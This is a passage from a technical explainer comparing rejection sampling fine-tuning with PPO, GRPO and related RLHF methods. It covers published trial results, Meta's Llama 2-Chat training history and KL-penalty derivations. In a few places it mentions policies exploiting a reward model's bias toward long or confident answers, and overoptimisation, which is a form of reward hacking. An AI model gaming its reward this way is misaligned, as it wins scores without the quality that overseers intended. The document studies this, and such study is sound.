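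The two methods are identical if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the samples are fresh at every step, and there is no baseline. The policy gradient then gives correct responses a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, which amounts to supervised fine-tuning on all the correct responses. SFT averages over the correct responses alone, but this only changes the step size.

Keeping one correct response per prompt gives hard prompts relatively more weight than the policy gradient does. If p is the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly, the average of ∇ ln π over correct responses is ∇p / p, whereas the prompt contributes ∇p to the policy gradient. When a correct response is sampled, a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time therefore counts 20 times as much as it would in the policy gradient, and a prompt that it solves half the time counts twice as much.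 Keeping every correct response instead lets easy prompts dominate the training set.

### Baselines without a value network

A developer who samples several responses per prompt can use their average reward as the baseline and drop the value network. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does this. For response i in a group, the advantage is

A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

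Every token in the response shares this advantage. For the four responses in the table, the weights become 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped update but usually moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss. If all responses to a prompt earn the same reward, their advantages are zero, so the prompt affects the policy only through any KL penalty.

REINFORCE, a much older and simpler policy-gradient method, uses neither clipping nor a separate value estimate for each token. Its leave-one-out version (RLOO) samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one by its reward minus the average reward of the others. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), this gives an unbiased estimate of the advantage without keeping a value network in memory. The subtraction also cancels any arbitrary offset shared by all the rewards for a prompt.

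### Breadth and depth

Touvron and colleagues say their two algorithms differ in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling has breadth because the policy tries K responses to each prompt, while PPO tries one. PPO has depth because each batch comes from a policy that has already learned from the previous batch. The policy that writes the last batch of a 400-iteration run has already had 3,192 gradient steps, whereas rejection sampling generates all of a round's responses before that round's first gradient step.

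Breadth helps find good responses that the policy seldom gives. If the policy produces an excellent answer to some prompt once in 20 attempts, ten samples have a 40% chance of including at least one, compared with 5% for a single sample. Depth lets small gains build on each other. If an early update raises that 5% to 10%, perhaps because the policy learned something from a similar prompt, the next attempt is twice as likely to produce an excellent answer that training can reinforce.

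As Touvron and colleagues note, repeating rejection sampling in rounds made this difference less pronounced. A developer could go further by sampling responses for one small batch of prompts, taking one gradient step on the winners, and sampling again. That procedure would have as much depth as PPO. RAFT's repeated cycles fall between those rounds and that procedure. GRPO instead closes the gap by changing the policy gradient method to use several responses to each prompt.

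Either method can have more or less depth, and using explicit negative weights is a separate choice. An experiment that compares one-shot rejection sampling with PPO changes both the depth and the use of negative weights, so its result is hard to interpret.

### Trials with a verifier

Recent comparisons mostly use problems with a definite answer and replace the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks the answer. They start all the methods from the same model, so they don't measure what PPO adds after rejection sampling.

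Xiong and colleagues trained two models on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. At each iteration, the current policy wrote four responses to each of 1,024 prompts, and the verifier gave each response a reward of 1 or −1. RAFT trained only on the correct responses. The researchers also tested RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT but still ignores wrong answers. They tuned every method separately and measured accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, averaging over 16 responses to each problem:

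| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT nearly matched PPO, and RAFT++ nearly matched GRPO. Every method sampled from the current policy, so depth was roughly equal, and discarding the wrong answers reduced performance only slightly.

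RAFT++, which trains only on positive examples, learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. The entropy of the RAFT++ policy had fallen much more quickly, which left it fewer new solutions to learn from. The researchers then raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets the probability of unlikely tokens increase more. Entropy stayed higher, and RAFT++ did better late in training. This supports their view that negative examples help mainly by keeping the policy varied.

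They also found that some negative examples do harm. When they removed prompts with four wrong answers from REINFORCE, the training reward improved considerably. With rewards of 1 and −1 and no baseline, training on such a prompt lowers the probability of all four responses without indicating a better one. GRPO automatically gives these responses zero weight, and Xiong and colleagues credit most of its advantage over REINFORCE to this filtering. That explanation seems incomplete, because subtracting each prompt's average reward also gives those responses zero weight, yet the reward did not improve when they made only that change to REINFORCE.

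Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, found a much larger gap. The model had to filter and transform a range of integers in several steps and report a single number. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The main comparison used 73 prompts that the model had solved in one to seven of eight attempts before fine-tuning. Chaudhry ran each method three times with different random seeds.

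For one-shot rejection sampling, the untrained model wrote 192 responses to each prompt, and fine-tuning made several passes over all the correct ones. A second version used three rounds of 64 responses per prompt, with each round sampling from the latest model. GRPO ran for 300 steps and sampled eight responses to each of eight prompts at every step. There was no KL penalty and only one update per batch, which left nothing for clipping to do. The GRPO runs were therefore plain policy gradients with a group baseline. Accuracy on 300 new problems, using the model's most likely token at each step, was as follows:

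| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% |
| One-shot rejection sampling | 66.9% |
| Three rounds of rejection sampling | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 77.8% |

Poor tuning of the rejection sampling runs is unlikely to explain this gap. Chaudhry tried nine configurations for each one-shot prompt set and only one for GRPO. GRPO generated more responses in the main comparison, 19,200 against 14,016, but it also led by 8.4 and 9.2 percentage points on two other prompt sets where the totals were equal. Responses that hit the length limit counted as wrong, and GRPO's hit it more often. Even if every cut-off response from the rejection sampling models had been correct, GRPO would still have led by at least 6 points.

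Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. On the 100 hardest test problems, the untrained model solved 29%, the one-shot rejection sampling models between 23% and 30%, and the GRPO models between 41% and 58%. GRPO made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the untrained model solved 98 of them, slightly more than the GRPO models did.

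One-shot rejection sampling raised the accuracy of the model's randomly sampled answers from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. But a control run of GRPO that rewarded only stating an answer in the right format, regardless of correctness, reached 60.3% on the same measure. The rejection sampling models may mostly have learned to finish their answers properly.

The three-round version recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points that separated one-shot rejection sampling from GRPO. This is weak evidence that fresher samples help, because the three-round version also trained for more steps, and evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. The remaining 7.7 points reflect the combined effect of several differences. GRPO learned from wrong answers, compared responses within groups, refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three, used a higher learning rate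 and generated more responses.

### Why the two results differ

Xiong and colleagues ran rejection sampling on hundreds of thousands of problems, sampling from the current policy at every iteration, while Chaudhry sampled only once or three times and reused the correct answers to at most 100 problems. Chaudhry says the results don't contradict the earlier ones, since no run refreshed the samples at every step. The simplest reading of both studies is that frequent resampling accounts for much of the policy gradient's advantage, and that a developer who resamples often enough loses relatively little by ignoring wrong answers.

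The balance between easy and hard prompts may also matter. Chaudhry kept every correct response, so easy prompts supplied more training examples than hard ones. In the set with equal shares of easy, medium and hard prompts, hard prompts supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training examples. GRPO generated eight responses each time it drew a prompt, regardless of difficulty, and its gains were concentrated on hard problems. A cap on the number of examples per prompt might have narrowed the gap.

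Restricting rejection sampling to prompts with both right and wrong answers did not narrow its gap with GRPO. Chaudhry had predicted before training that this would recover most of GRPO's advantage, since those are the prompts GRPO initially learns from. Accuracy instead fell by 2.7 points compared with the full mixed set. The drop is small enough to be noise, but there was no sign of the predicted gain.

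Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, isolated the effect of negative weights more directly. They trained three small models on 1,800 school mathematics problems with GRPO, and again with a version that used the same sampling procedure but set every negative advantage to zero. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five English benchmarks rose from 32.8% to 37.3% with negative weights and to 35.7% without them. For a 0.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO raised accuracy from 19.8% to 25.6%, while the positive-only version lowered it to 17.0% and RAFT lowered it to 8.7%.

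Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is essential, but it was clearly necessary only for the smallest model. Their other results are also a reason for caution about small differences. REINFORCE without a baseline should behave much like RAFT when rewards are close to 0 or 1, yet it scored 14 points higher on the smallest model and 5 points lower on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Details such as which correct responses a method keeps can evidently matter as much as the sign of the weights.

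Using a verifier also removes a central problem of RLHF, which is that a policy can learn to exploit a reward model's bias toward long or confident answers. These studies therefore can't show which method is more robust to a flawed reward model.

### Trials with a learned reward model

Two older studies trained competing methods against the same learned reward model. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model after SFT and trained a reward model on preferences between its responses to 10,000 instructions. Its "expert iteration" was one round of rejection sampling fine-tuning. Human judges then compared each model's responses with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The researchers also ran the whole experiment with language models in place of human annotators:

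| Method | Win rate, human preferences | Win rate, simulated preferences |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 44.3% | 36.7% |
| One round of rejection sampling fine-tuning | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| Best of 1,024 at answering time | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% |

With human preferences, PPO raised the win rate by 10.8 points, and selecting the best of many samples raised it by 6.4. Fine-tuning on selected samples raised it by only 1.4, which is within the margin of error. The reward model could evidently identify better responses, but one round of imitation did not transfer most of that benefit to the policy.

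Some of PPO's gain may come from longer responses. The average response grew from 278 characters after SFT to about 640 after PPO, and the judges tended to prefer longer responses. PPO also had to be stopped carefully, because the reward kept rising after the win rate had peaked and begun to fall. The full runs lasted 390 steps, but performance usually peaked very early, and the best model trained on simulated preferences came from step 40.

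Ahmadian and colleagues reached a different ranking in 2024. They trained models to summarise posts and to hold helpful, harmless conversations, with the same reward model for every method within each setting. GPT-4 judged the results against reference responses. The figures are win rates:

| Method | Samples per prompt | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
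| PPO | 1 | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| REINFORCE | 1 | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RAFT | 2 | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% |
| RAFT | 4 | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

RAFT beat PPO in every setting, the reverse of the *AlpacaFarm* result. But PPO seems to have gone wrong in at least one of these runs. In the Llama dialogue experiment, its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RAFT and RLOO with four samples. In *AlpacaFarm*, PPO more than doubled response length. Because the results are so sensitive to implementation, neither study establishes how a well-tuned PPO compares with well-tuned rejection sampling.

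The comparison between RAFT and RLOO is more informative, because both sampled the same number of responses from the current policy and differed mainly in how they weighted them. RLOO won all six matched comparisons, by an average of 5.2 points with two samples per prompt and 2.4 points with four. As in the verifier studies, when both methods resample continually, the one that also learns from below-average responses does somewhat better.

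Ahmadian and colleagues then added random noise to the rewards to imitate an unreliable reward model. At the two higher noise levels, RAFT's reward fell much further than RLOO's. RAFT trains only on the highest-scoring response to each prompt, so an error that changes which response scores highest changes the whole update for that prompt. RLOO trains on every response in the group, so if one is scored wrongly, the others still provide some useful signal.

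## The documented case: Llama 2-Chat from its first to its fifth version

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat with rejection sampling fine-tuning followed by PPO, whereas the trials above compared the two methods. Its July 2023 paper is the main public record of the combination. Meta trained five versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, as weekly batches of human preferences came in. According to Touvron and colleagues, Meta used only rejection sampling "until RLHF (V4)", and after that applied PPO to the rejection sampling checkpoint "before sampling again".

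| Version | Update | Source of the selected answers |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | Rejection sampling | The model after SFT |
| V2 | Rejection sampling | V1 |
| V3 | Rejection sampling | V2 |
| V4 | Rejection sampling | All earlier versions |
| V5 | Rejection sampling, then PPO | All earlier versions |

Meta explicitly states the source of the samples used to train V3. The entries for V1 and V2 follow from Meta's rule that, up to V3, each version trained only on samples from the previous version.

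Llama 2-Chat's documented training alternates very little between rejection sampling and PPO. Meta mentions PPO by name only with V5, so four versions appear to have been trained by rejection sampling alone and one by rejection sampling followed by PPO. The paper says Meta used only rejection sampling "until" V4, and if that excludes V4 itself, PPO may have arrived one version earlier. The words "before sampling again" imply that Meta drew new samples from a model trained with PPO, but the paper describes no sixth version trained on them. Llama 2-Chat is good evidence that repeated rejection sampling can produce a strong chat model and that a PPO stage can follow it, but it provides almost no evidence about alternating the two for many rounds.

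### What each version trained on

At each stage, Meta sampled from the most recent 70-billion-parameter model and selected answers with its best reward model at the time. The paper calls the process iterative, which could mean that Meta sampled and trained many times within a single version.

Each version of Llama 2-Chat apparently involved only one round of rejection sampling and fine-tuning. On the Hugging Face page for the paper by Touvron and colleagues, a reader who signs as Lewis posted replies from two of its authors, with their permission. One of them, Louis Martin, wrote that the team sampled answers to the whole dataset from one checkpoint, selected the best for each prompt, and then fine-tuned once on the result. A commenter summarised this correspondence under *LLM Training*, Raschka's explainer on RLHF, which covers the same pipeline. Raschka asked in reply whether "iteratively"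 therefore meant one collection and one update per version. No Meta author confirmed this in the thread, so it is Raschka's inference, but Martin's reply supports it. If it is right, the five versions involved five rejection sampling updates in all, each on a very large dataset.

Martin also wrote that rejection sampling used every prompt from the reward model's training data. Meta's own collection eventually held 1,418,091 comparisons, so even with K = 10, Meta would have generated about 14 million answers for the last version. *Code Llama* (2023) reports that Meta trained its coding assistant partly on the "RLHF V5" dataset, which combined thousands of SFT examples with "millions" of rejection sampling examples. One winner for each of Meta's own prompts would give only about 1.4 million examples, so the dataset probably also included winners from earlier versions, winners for prompts from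 public datasets, or both.

PPO used far fewer prompts. Martin said that it used "most" of the same data, but even the longest runs processed no more than 204,800 prompts, or 14% of Meta's collection. Martin was probably referring to the pool from which PPO drew its prompts.

Meta also used the model to generate training answers in two other ways. Ghost Attention, which the team introduced after V3, addressed the model's tendency to stop following an instruction such as "act as Napoleon" after a few turns. The team attached the instruction to every user message, sampled replies from the latest model, and fine-tuned on the conversations with the instruction left only in the first message. For safety, the team added a cautionary preamble to adversarial prompts, generated answers, and trained the model to give those answers without the preamble. Some of these answers were worse than the originals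 because they contained vague warnings. Meta therefore kept the new answer only where the safety reward model scored it above the original, in effect a best-of-2 selection.

### Passing the answers to smaller models

Only the 70B model generated samples for rejection sampling. Meta fine-tuned the 7B, 13B and 34B models on the 70B model's selected answers, a form of distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Meta therefore did not have to generate and score K answers per prompt at every size. The smaller models may also have learned from better examples than they could have produced themselves, as GPT-Neo did when Dong and colleagues trained it on a larger model's best samples.

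Touvron and colleagues left the effect of this distillation for future work, so they report no comparison with a small model trained on its own highest-scoring answers. The best-of-K formulas don't determine the effect either, because they describe how selection changes the distribution of the model that generated the samples, and the 70B model's highest-scoring answer could be one that the 7B model would almost never write.

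Meta published PPO settings for all four sizes. If every size went through both steps, PPO was the main stage at which the smaller models learned from scores on their own answers. The 7B model could then have had more for PPO to correct than the 70B model, whose rejection sampling data came from its own earlier versions. Meta published no comparison by size that would test this.

Thomas Scialom, who led the Llama 2 project, said in Latent Space's *Training Llama 2, 3 & 4* that Meta also used answers generated by Llama 2-Chat to start the post-training of Llama 3, with almost no human-written answers.

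### The version that forgot how to rhyme

V3 was better than its predecessors overall but worse at some tasks. Touvron and colleagues read its output and found that it struggled more than earlier versions to write rhyming poems. They connect this to their rule of selecting answers only from the preceding version's samples. They describe the decline as forgetting, the loss of an old skill during new training, and leave its causes to further research.

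Such a rule could cause the model to lose a skill. Suppose V2 rhymes correctly in 70% of its poems and the reward model's scores don't depend on rhyme. About 70% of the winning poems will then rhyme, however large K is. V3 learns from these poems, and if it imitates them imperfectly, it may rhyme only 60% of the time. The next version would then learn from even worse samples. Selection protects a skill only if the reward model gives lower scores to responses that lack it. Small losses in other skills can add up from version to version.

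From V4 onwards, Meta added top-scoring samples from all earlier versions, so if V1 wrote better rhymes than V3, its top-scoring poems were back in the training data. The team reports "considerable enhancements in performance" and says the change dealt with the problem, but it published no figures.

The paper doesn't explain how Meta chose the older samples. The team could have rescored every version's answers with the newest reward model and kept the best one for each prompt. It could also have reused the answers that earlier reward models had scored highest, but then some of those models' mistakes would have stayed in the training data. Comparing old scores directly with new ones would have been invalid, because each reward model's scores have a different, arbitrary zero point.

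Pooling may not account for all of the improvement, because other things changed at around the same time. V4 had a newer reward model and more prompts, and it came after Ghost Attention was introduced. The pretrained model may have changed as well. Scialom told Latent Space that the project started from Llama 1, and the paper says the team first applied Ghost Attention to Llama 1. Meta doesn't say which version was the first to use Llama 2.

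Even so, keeping some old data is a simple precaution, and Meta took a similar one with its coding assistant. According to *Code Llama*, the instruction-tuning data included 6% from the code dataset and 2% from a natural language dataset, to keep the model from losing its general coding and language abilities.

### Win rates against ChatGPT

Meta tracked progress by comparing each version's answers with ChatGPT's on 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts. It first scored the answers with its own helpfulness and safety reward models. By these scores, Llama 2-Chat won more than half of the comparisons on both helpfulness and safety after V3. A win rate avoids arbitrary offsets because it compares two answers to the same prompt. But Meta had trained these reward models largely on answers from Llama 2-Chat, and had trained every version on answers that such models scored highly. Touvron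 and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour their model.

They therefore repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge, swapping the order of the two answers at random. Llama 2-Chat's advantage shrank, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

Meta's chart of these results plots V5 twice, once without PPO and once with it. Raschka reads the chart as showing that the version with PPO is better. This is the only published comparison of Llama 2-Chat before and after the PPO step, and the paper neither discusses nor quantifies the gap.

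PPO directly optimises the reward model's score, so a higher win rate under Meta's reward models mainly confirms that the optimisation worked. Overoptimisation could produce the same rise. GPT-4 had no part in the training, so a gain under GPT-4 is better evidence of higher quality, but it would still need to be fairly large. With 584 prompts and a win rate near 60%, the margin of error for a single version is about 4 percentage points, and the margin for the difference between two versions is usually larger.

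A better result with PPO also would not show that PPO itself was responsible, because the version with PPO had received more training than the version without it. A fair control would have used the same amount of compute for another pass of rejection sampling.

### What human judges found

In the human evaluation, three annotators judged each pair of answers, across about 4,000 prompts. Against the gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 version of ChatGPT, the 70B model won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Excluding ties, its win rate was 52.6%. Meta excluded ties in its summary of GPT-4's judgements, and if it also did so in the chart of versions, GPT-4 chose Llama 2-Chat's answers noticeably more often than people did. The two evaluations used different prompts, so this comparison is approximate.

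The result also depended on the setup. Both models received a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that Meta had written for Llama 2-Chat. When the team removed it for ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%, a much larger change than the 3.5-point lead in the main result. The annotators agreed less with one another on this comparison than on those with a clear winner, and the prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks. Llama 2-Chat was roughly level with ChatGPT in ordinary conversation, as Meta also concluded.

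None of these published results compares one version with another. During each round of annotation, the team sampled from both the new model and the previous one, partly to check that the new one had not become worse. Scialom told Latent Space that this automatically gave a human win rate for every new model against its predecessor. The paper doesn't include these win rates, which would show how much each round added.

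There is some human evidence of progress on safety. Meta measured how many prompts each expert tester could write per hour that triggered an unsafe answer. For the 7B model, the figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. This large improvement reflects the combined effects of preference data, safety demonstrations, the cautionary preambles, rejection sampling fine-tuning and PPO.

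Meta also plotted the distribution of reward scores for successive models, from SFT to the later RLHF versions. The worst answers gradually disappeared and the distribution shifted upwards, as the mathematics of best-of-K predicts.

### What the paper leaves open

The paper and its authors' replies give different starting weights for each version. In a passage on sampling temperature, Touvron and colleagues write that each new RLHF version starts "from the base model". Their experiment on safety data is consistent with this, because they fine-tuned the pretrained model on up to about a million examples. But Martin replied that the team fine-tuned the checkpoint that had generated the samples.

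If every version restarted from the pretrained model, V3 could learn V2's skills only from V2's selected answers, and would be worse at any skill those answers demonstrated poorly. The loss of rhyming fits this account well. If training continued from V2, V3 would have started with V2's ability to rhyme, and the new training must have overwritten it. A later round that restarted could likewise inherit PPO's improvements only through answers sampled from the PPO-trained model.

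Meta never states K, the number of samples per prompt it used for training. Its plot of scores for up to 100 samples per prompt doesn't establish this number. Without it, nobody outside Meta can calculate how strongly each round optimised against the reward model, or compare that with the PPO stage.

The reference policy for PPO is uncertain too. The paper's formula penalises divergence from "the original policy", and nearby text describes the pretrained language model as the policy that PPO optimises. But in the version history, PPO starts from the rejection sampling checkpoint. Kevin Stone, a co-author, refers to log-probabilities from the "initial policy" in replies on the paper's page. He most likely means the checkpoint at the start of the PPO run, in which case the penalty did not count any divergence that rejection sampling had already introduced. With Meta's settings, the choice probably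 had little effect. At a penalty weight of 0.005, even 20 nats of existing divergence would lower the average reward by only 0.1, about a tenth of a standard deviation of the scores.

Meta reports no experiment on the order of rejection sampling and PPO. It didn't publish results for PPO straight after SFT, PPO in the early versions, or rejection sampling after PPO. Raschka also notes the lack of a comparison with a model trained by PPO alone. Time pressure may explain the gap. Scialom told Latent Space that no other developer had published which algorithm to use at this scale or how often to retrain, so the team had to work this out very quickly.

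Meta's choice of order may therefore be weak evidence of which order is best. In *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Taylor, a co-author of the Llama 2 paper, warned Lambert against reading too much into such choices. He said laboratories often pick a method because it is practical or because the researcher in charge prefers it. Rejection sampling was practical for the early versions because it could reuse the SFT code while Meta was still building the rest of its RLHF system.

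## What each step does to the other

When a developer alternates rejection sampling and PPO, each step changes the policy that the next one starts from. Rejection sampling fine-tuning affects which responses PPO samples and sometimes which reference policy PPO's KL penalty uses. PPO affects how much the K samples in the next rejection sampling step differ from one another.

### A head start for PPO

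PPO can reinforce a good answer only when the policy samples it. If the policy gives the best answer to a prompt 1% of the time and PPO samples one response per prompt, that answer takes about 100 attempts on average to appear. Selecting the best of 10 responses raises the probability to 9.6%, so a policy that imitated the selected responses perfectly would give the best answer about once in 10 attempts.

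This also shortens training. Suppose the good answer earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and a single weight θ sets the answer's probability, p = σ(θ). The average policy gradient for θ is p(1 − p), and a small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Under plain gradient ascent, p therefore grows at the rate

dp/dt = p² (1 − p)²

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Growth is very slow while p is small. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 108 units of t, but raising it from 0.096 to 0.5 takes only 14. In a real network, prompts share weights, so progress on one can speed up another, but rare answers are still the slow part.

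Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, tested such a head start with a verifier. They took a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 4,428 olympiad mathematics problems, and fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers. They then trained both the original and the fine-tuned model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips prompts whose responses all earn the same reward. Accuracy on three sets of competition problems was as follows:

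| Training | Samples per prompt in DAPO | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.2% | 46.7% | 30.5% | 45.5% |
| Rejection sampling only | – | 62.1% | 46.8% | 31.3% | 46.7% |
| DAPO only | 16 | 63.2% | 54.3% | 36.1% | 51.2% |
| Rejection sampling, then DAPO | 16 | 66.2% | 57.8% | 35.0% | 53.0% |
| DAPO only | 64 | 67.1% | 60.5% | 39.8% | 55.8% |
| Rejection sampling, then DAPO | 64 | 68.3% | 60.8% | 38.3% | 55.8% |

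The head start added 1.8 points on average with 16 samples per prompt and nothing with 64. This fits the explanation above, because 64 samples already contain many of the rare correct answers. PPO with a single sample per prompt should benefit more, although Wu and colleagues didn't test it. PPO can also draw more samples per prompt. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) ran PPO with 1 to 16 responses per prompt and found that increasing the number from 1 to 4 produced the largest improvement.

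Rejection sampling cannot help with a problem that the model never solves. Wu and colleagues therefore showed the model the first 80% of a human solution as a hint and let it write its own. With hints, the model solved some problems that it had failed to solve in 64 ordinary attempts, and these made up 5.85% of the set. When they added such answers to the fine-tuning data, the final average with 64 samples rose to 57.3%. A first step seems to raise the final result most when it supplies answers that the model would not have found in the second step.

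*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) directly compares rejection sampling fine-tuning, PPO and the two combined on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained to answer questions with citations. Rejection sampling fine-tuning generally improved the model more than PPO did, and applying PPO after it gave the best results. However, the combination received more training than either method alone, and the researchers didn't try the reverse order. They also used essentially the same automatic measures as rewards and as test scores, so the experiment could not detect overoptimisation.

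In tasks where a model acts over many steps, the first stage can also correct basic errors. *T²PO* (2026) describes how malformed actions add noise to early reinforcement learning, and addresses this with one epoch of fine-tuning on the model's own high-scoring attempts.

### The policy that PPO aims for

How much of the first step's gain survives PPO depends on the KL penalty. For a single prompt, PPO with a penalty tries to maximise

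J(π) = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))], summing over all responses y

To find the maximum, define a new policy by reweighting the reference policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Substituting this for r(y) in J cancels the reference policy inside the sum and leaves

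J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, build their theory of RLHF on this solution, which they call the Gibbs policy.

The policy from which PPO starts does not appear in the formula. If the reference is the original model, a PPO run that converges perfectly ends in the same place whether or not rejection sampling came first. Rejection sampling can then only affect how quickly PPO gets there. If the reference is instead the rejection sampling checkpoint, the first step is part of the solution. Suppose selection multiplied the original probability of response y by a factor w(y). PPO then converges to a policy proportional to

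π_0(y) × w(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π_0 is the original model.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The original model produces them with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

Best-of-10 selection returns A only if all ten samples are A, which has probability 0.90^10, or 0.349. It returns C if at least one sample is C, which has probability 1 − 0.99^10, or 0.096. It returns B with the remaining probability, 0.556. Assume that fine-tuning reproduces these probabilities exactly.

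PPO now starts from this checkpoint with β = 1. If the reference is also the checkpoint, the formula multiplies the checkpoint's three probabilities by 1, e and e², which gives 0.349, 1.511 and 0.707. Dividing by their sum gives final probabilities of 0.136, 0.589 and 0.275. If the reference is the original model, the products are 0.900, 0.245 and 0.074, and the final probabilities are 0.739, 0.201 and 0.061.

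| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.11 | 0 |
| After best-of-10 | 0.349 | 0.556 | 0.096 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Then PPO, checkpoint as reference | 0.136 | 0.589 | 0.275 | 1.14 | 1.76 |
| Then PPO, original as reference | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

With the original model as reference, PPO undoes much of the first step, and the expected reward falls from 0.75 to 0.32. PPO is working correctly, because at β = 1 its objective subtracts one unit of reward for each nat of divergence from the reference. Best-of-10 raised the reward by 0.64 but moved the policy 0.90 nats, so the checkpoint's penalised reward is −0.15, which is lower than the original model's 0.11.

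With the checkpoint as reference, PPO keeps the gain and adds to it, but the penalty measures only how far the policy moves from the checkpoint. The final policy is 0.20 nats from the checkpoint and 1.76 nats from the original model. If the reward model is accurate only near the original model, this penalty protects much less than it appears to.

The choice of reference model matters less when β is smaller. When β is below about 0.54, PPO with the original model as reference ends with a higher expected reward than the checkpoint it started from. At β = 0.1, PPO with either reference converges to a policy that gives C more than 99.9% of the time. Meta used even smaller penalty weights, 0.005 and 0.01.

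### If PPO stops early

PPO runs usually stop before they converge, so the starting point matters too. If the checkpoint is also the reference model, the KL penalty starts at zero, so the first updates follow the rewards.

With the original model as reference, the penalty already applies before the first update. The checkpoint's penalised rewards are 0.95 for A, −0.82 for B and −0.26 for C. A is the worst answer but has the highest penalised reward, because rejection sampling made it much rarer than it was in the original model. The first updates therefore start to make A more likely again.

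If PPO moves the log-probabilities in a straight line from the starting policy to the final one, stopping halfway gives an expected reward of 0.94 with the checkpoint as reference and 0.53 with the original model as reference. Stopping early therefore gives up some of PPO's additional gain when the reference is the checkpoint, but preserves some of the first step's gain when the reference is the original model.

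### Moving the reference between steps

PPO can undo the rejection sampling step when it penalizes divergence from the initial SFT model. According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), developers almost always use this model as the reference. A developer who adds rejection sampling to an existing PPO pipeline may need to change the reference or use a small penalty.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues keep the reference fixed at the SFT model in every round. They contrast this with methods that use the previous round's policy as the reference. Those methods limit the movement in each round, but the movements add up, and the estimated reward eventually dominates the final policy. Under the formula, two converged PPO runs at β = 1, with the same reward model and the reference moved in between, multiply the original probabilities by exp(r) twice. This gives exp(2r), the same as one run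 at β = 0.5. With a penalty weight of β, k such runs have the same optimum as a single run at β/k.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long runs with a fixed reference, the KL term can come to dominate the loss and make the updates smaller and smaller. The remedy was to replace the reference periodically with a recent copy of the policy and restart the optimiser.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether moving the reference differs in practice from using a weaker penalty. They trained models to summarise posts with a GRPO variant and scored the summaries with a gold reward model. The win rates against reference summaries were:

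| Model | Fixed reference | Reference moved periodically |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, no smaller β with a fixed reference matched the version with a moving reference, although under the formula, suitable values should give the same optimum. Two runs with similar scores from the trained reward model had clearly different gold scores. The researchers attribute this to longer training before each move of the reference, which lets the policy settle where small changes in its weights barely affect the reward. They say the reward model tends to be more accurate there.

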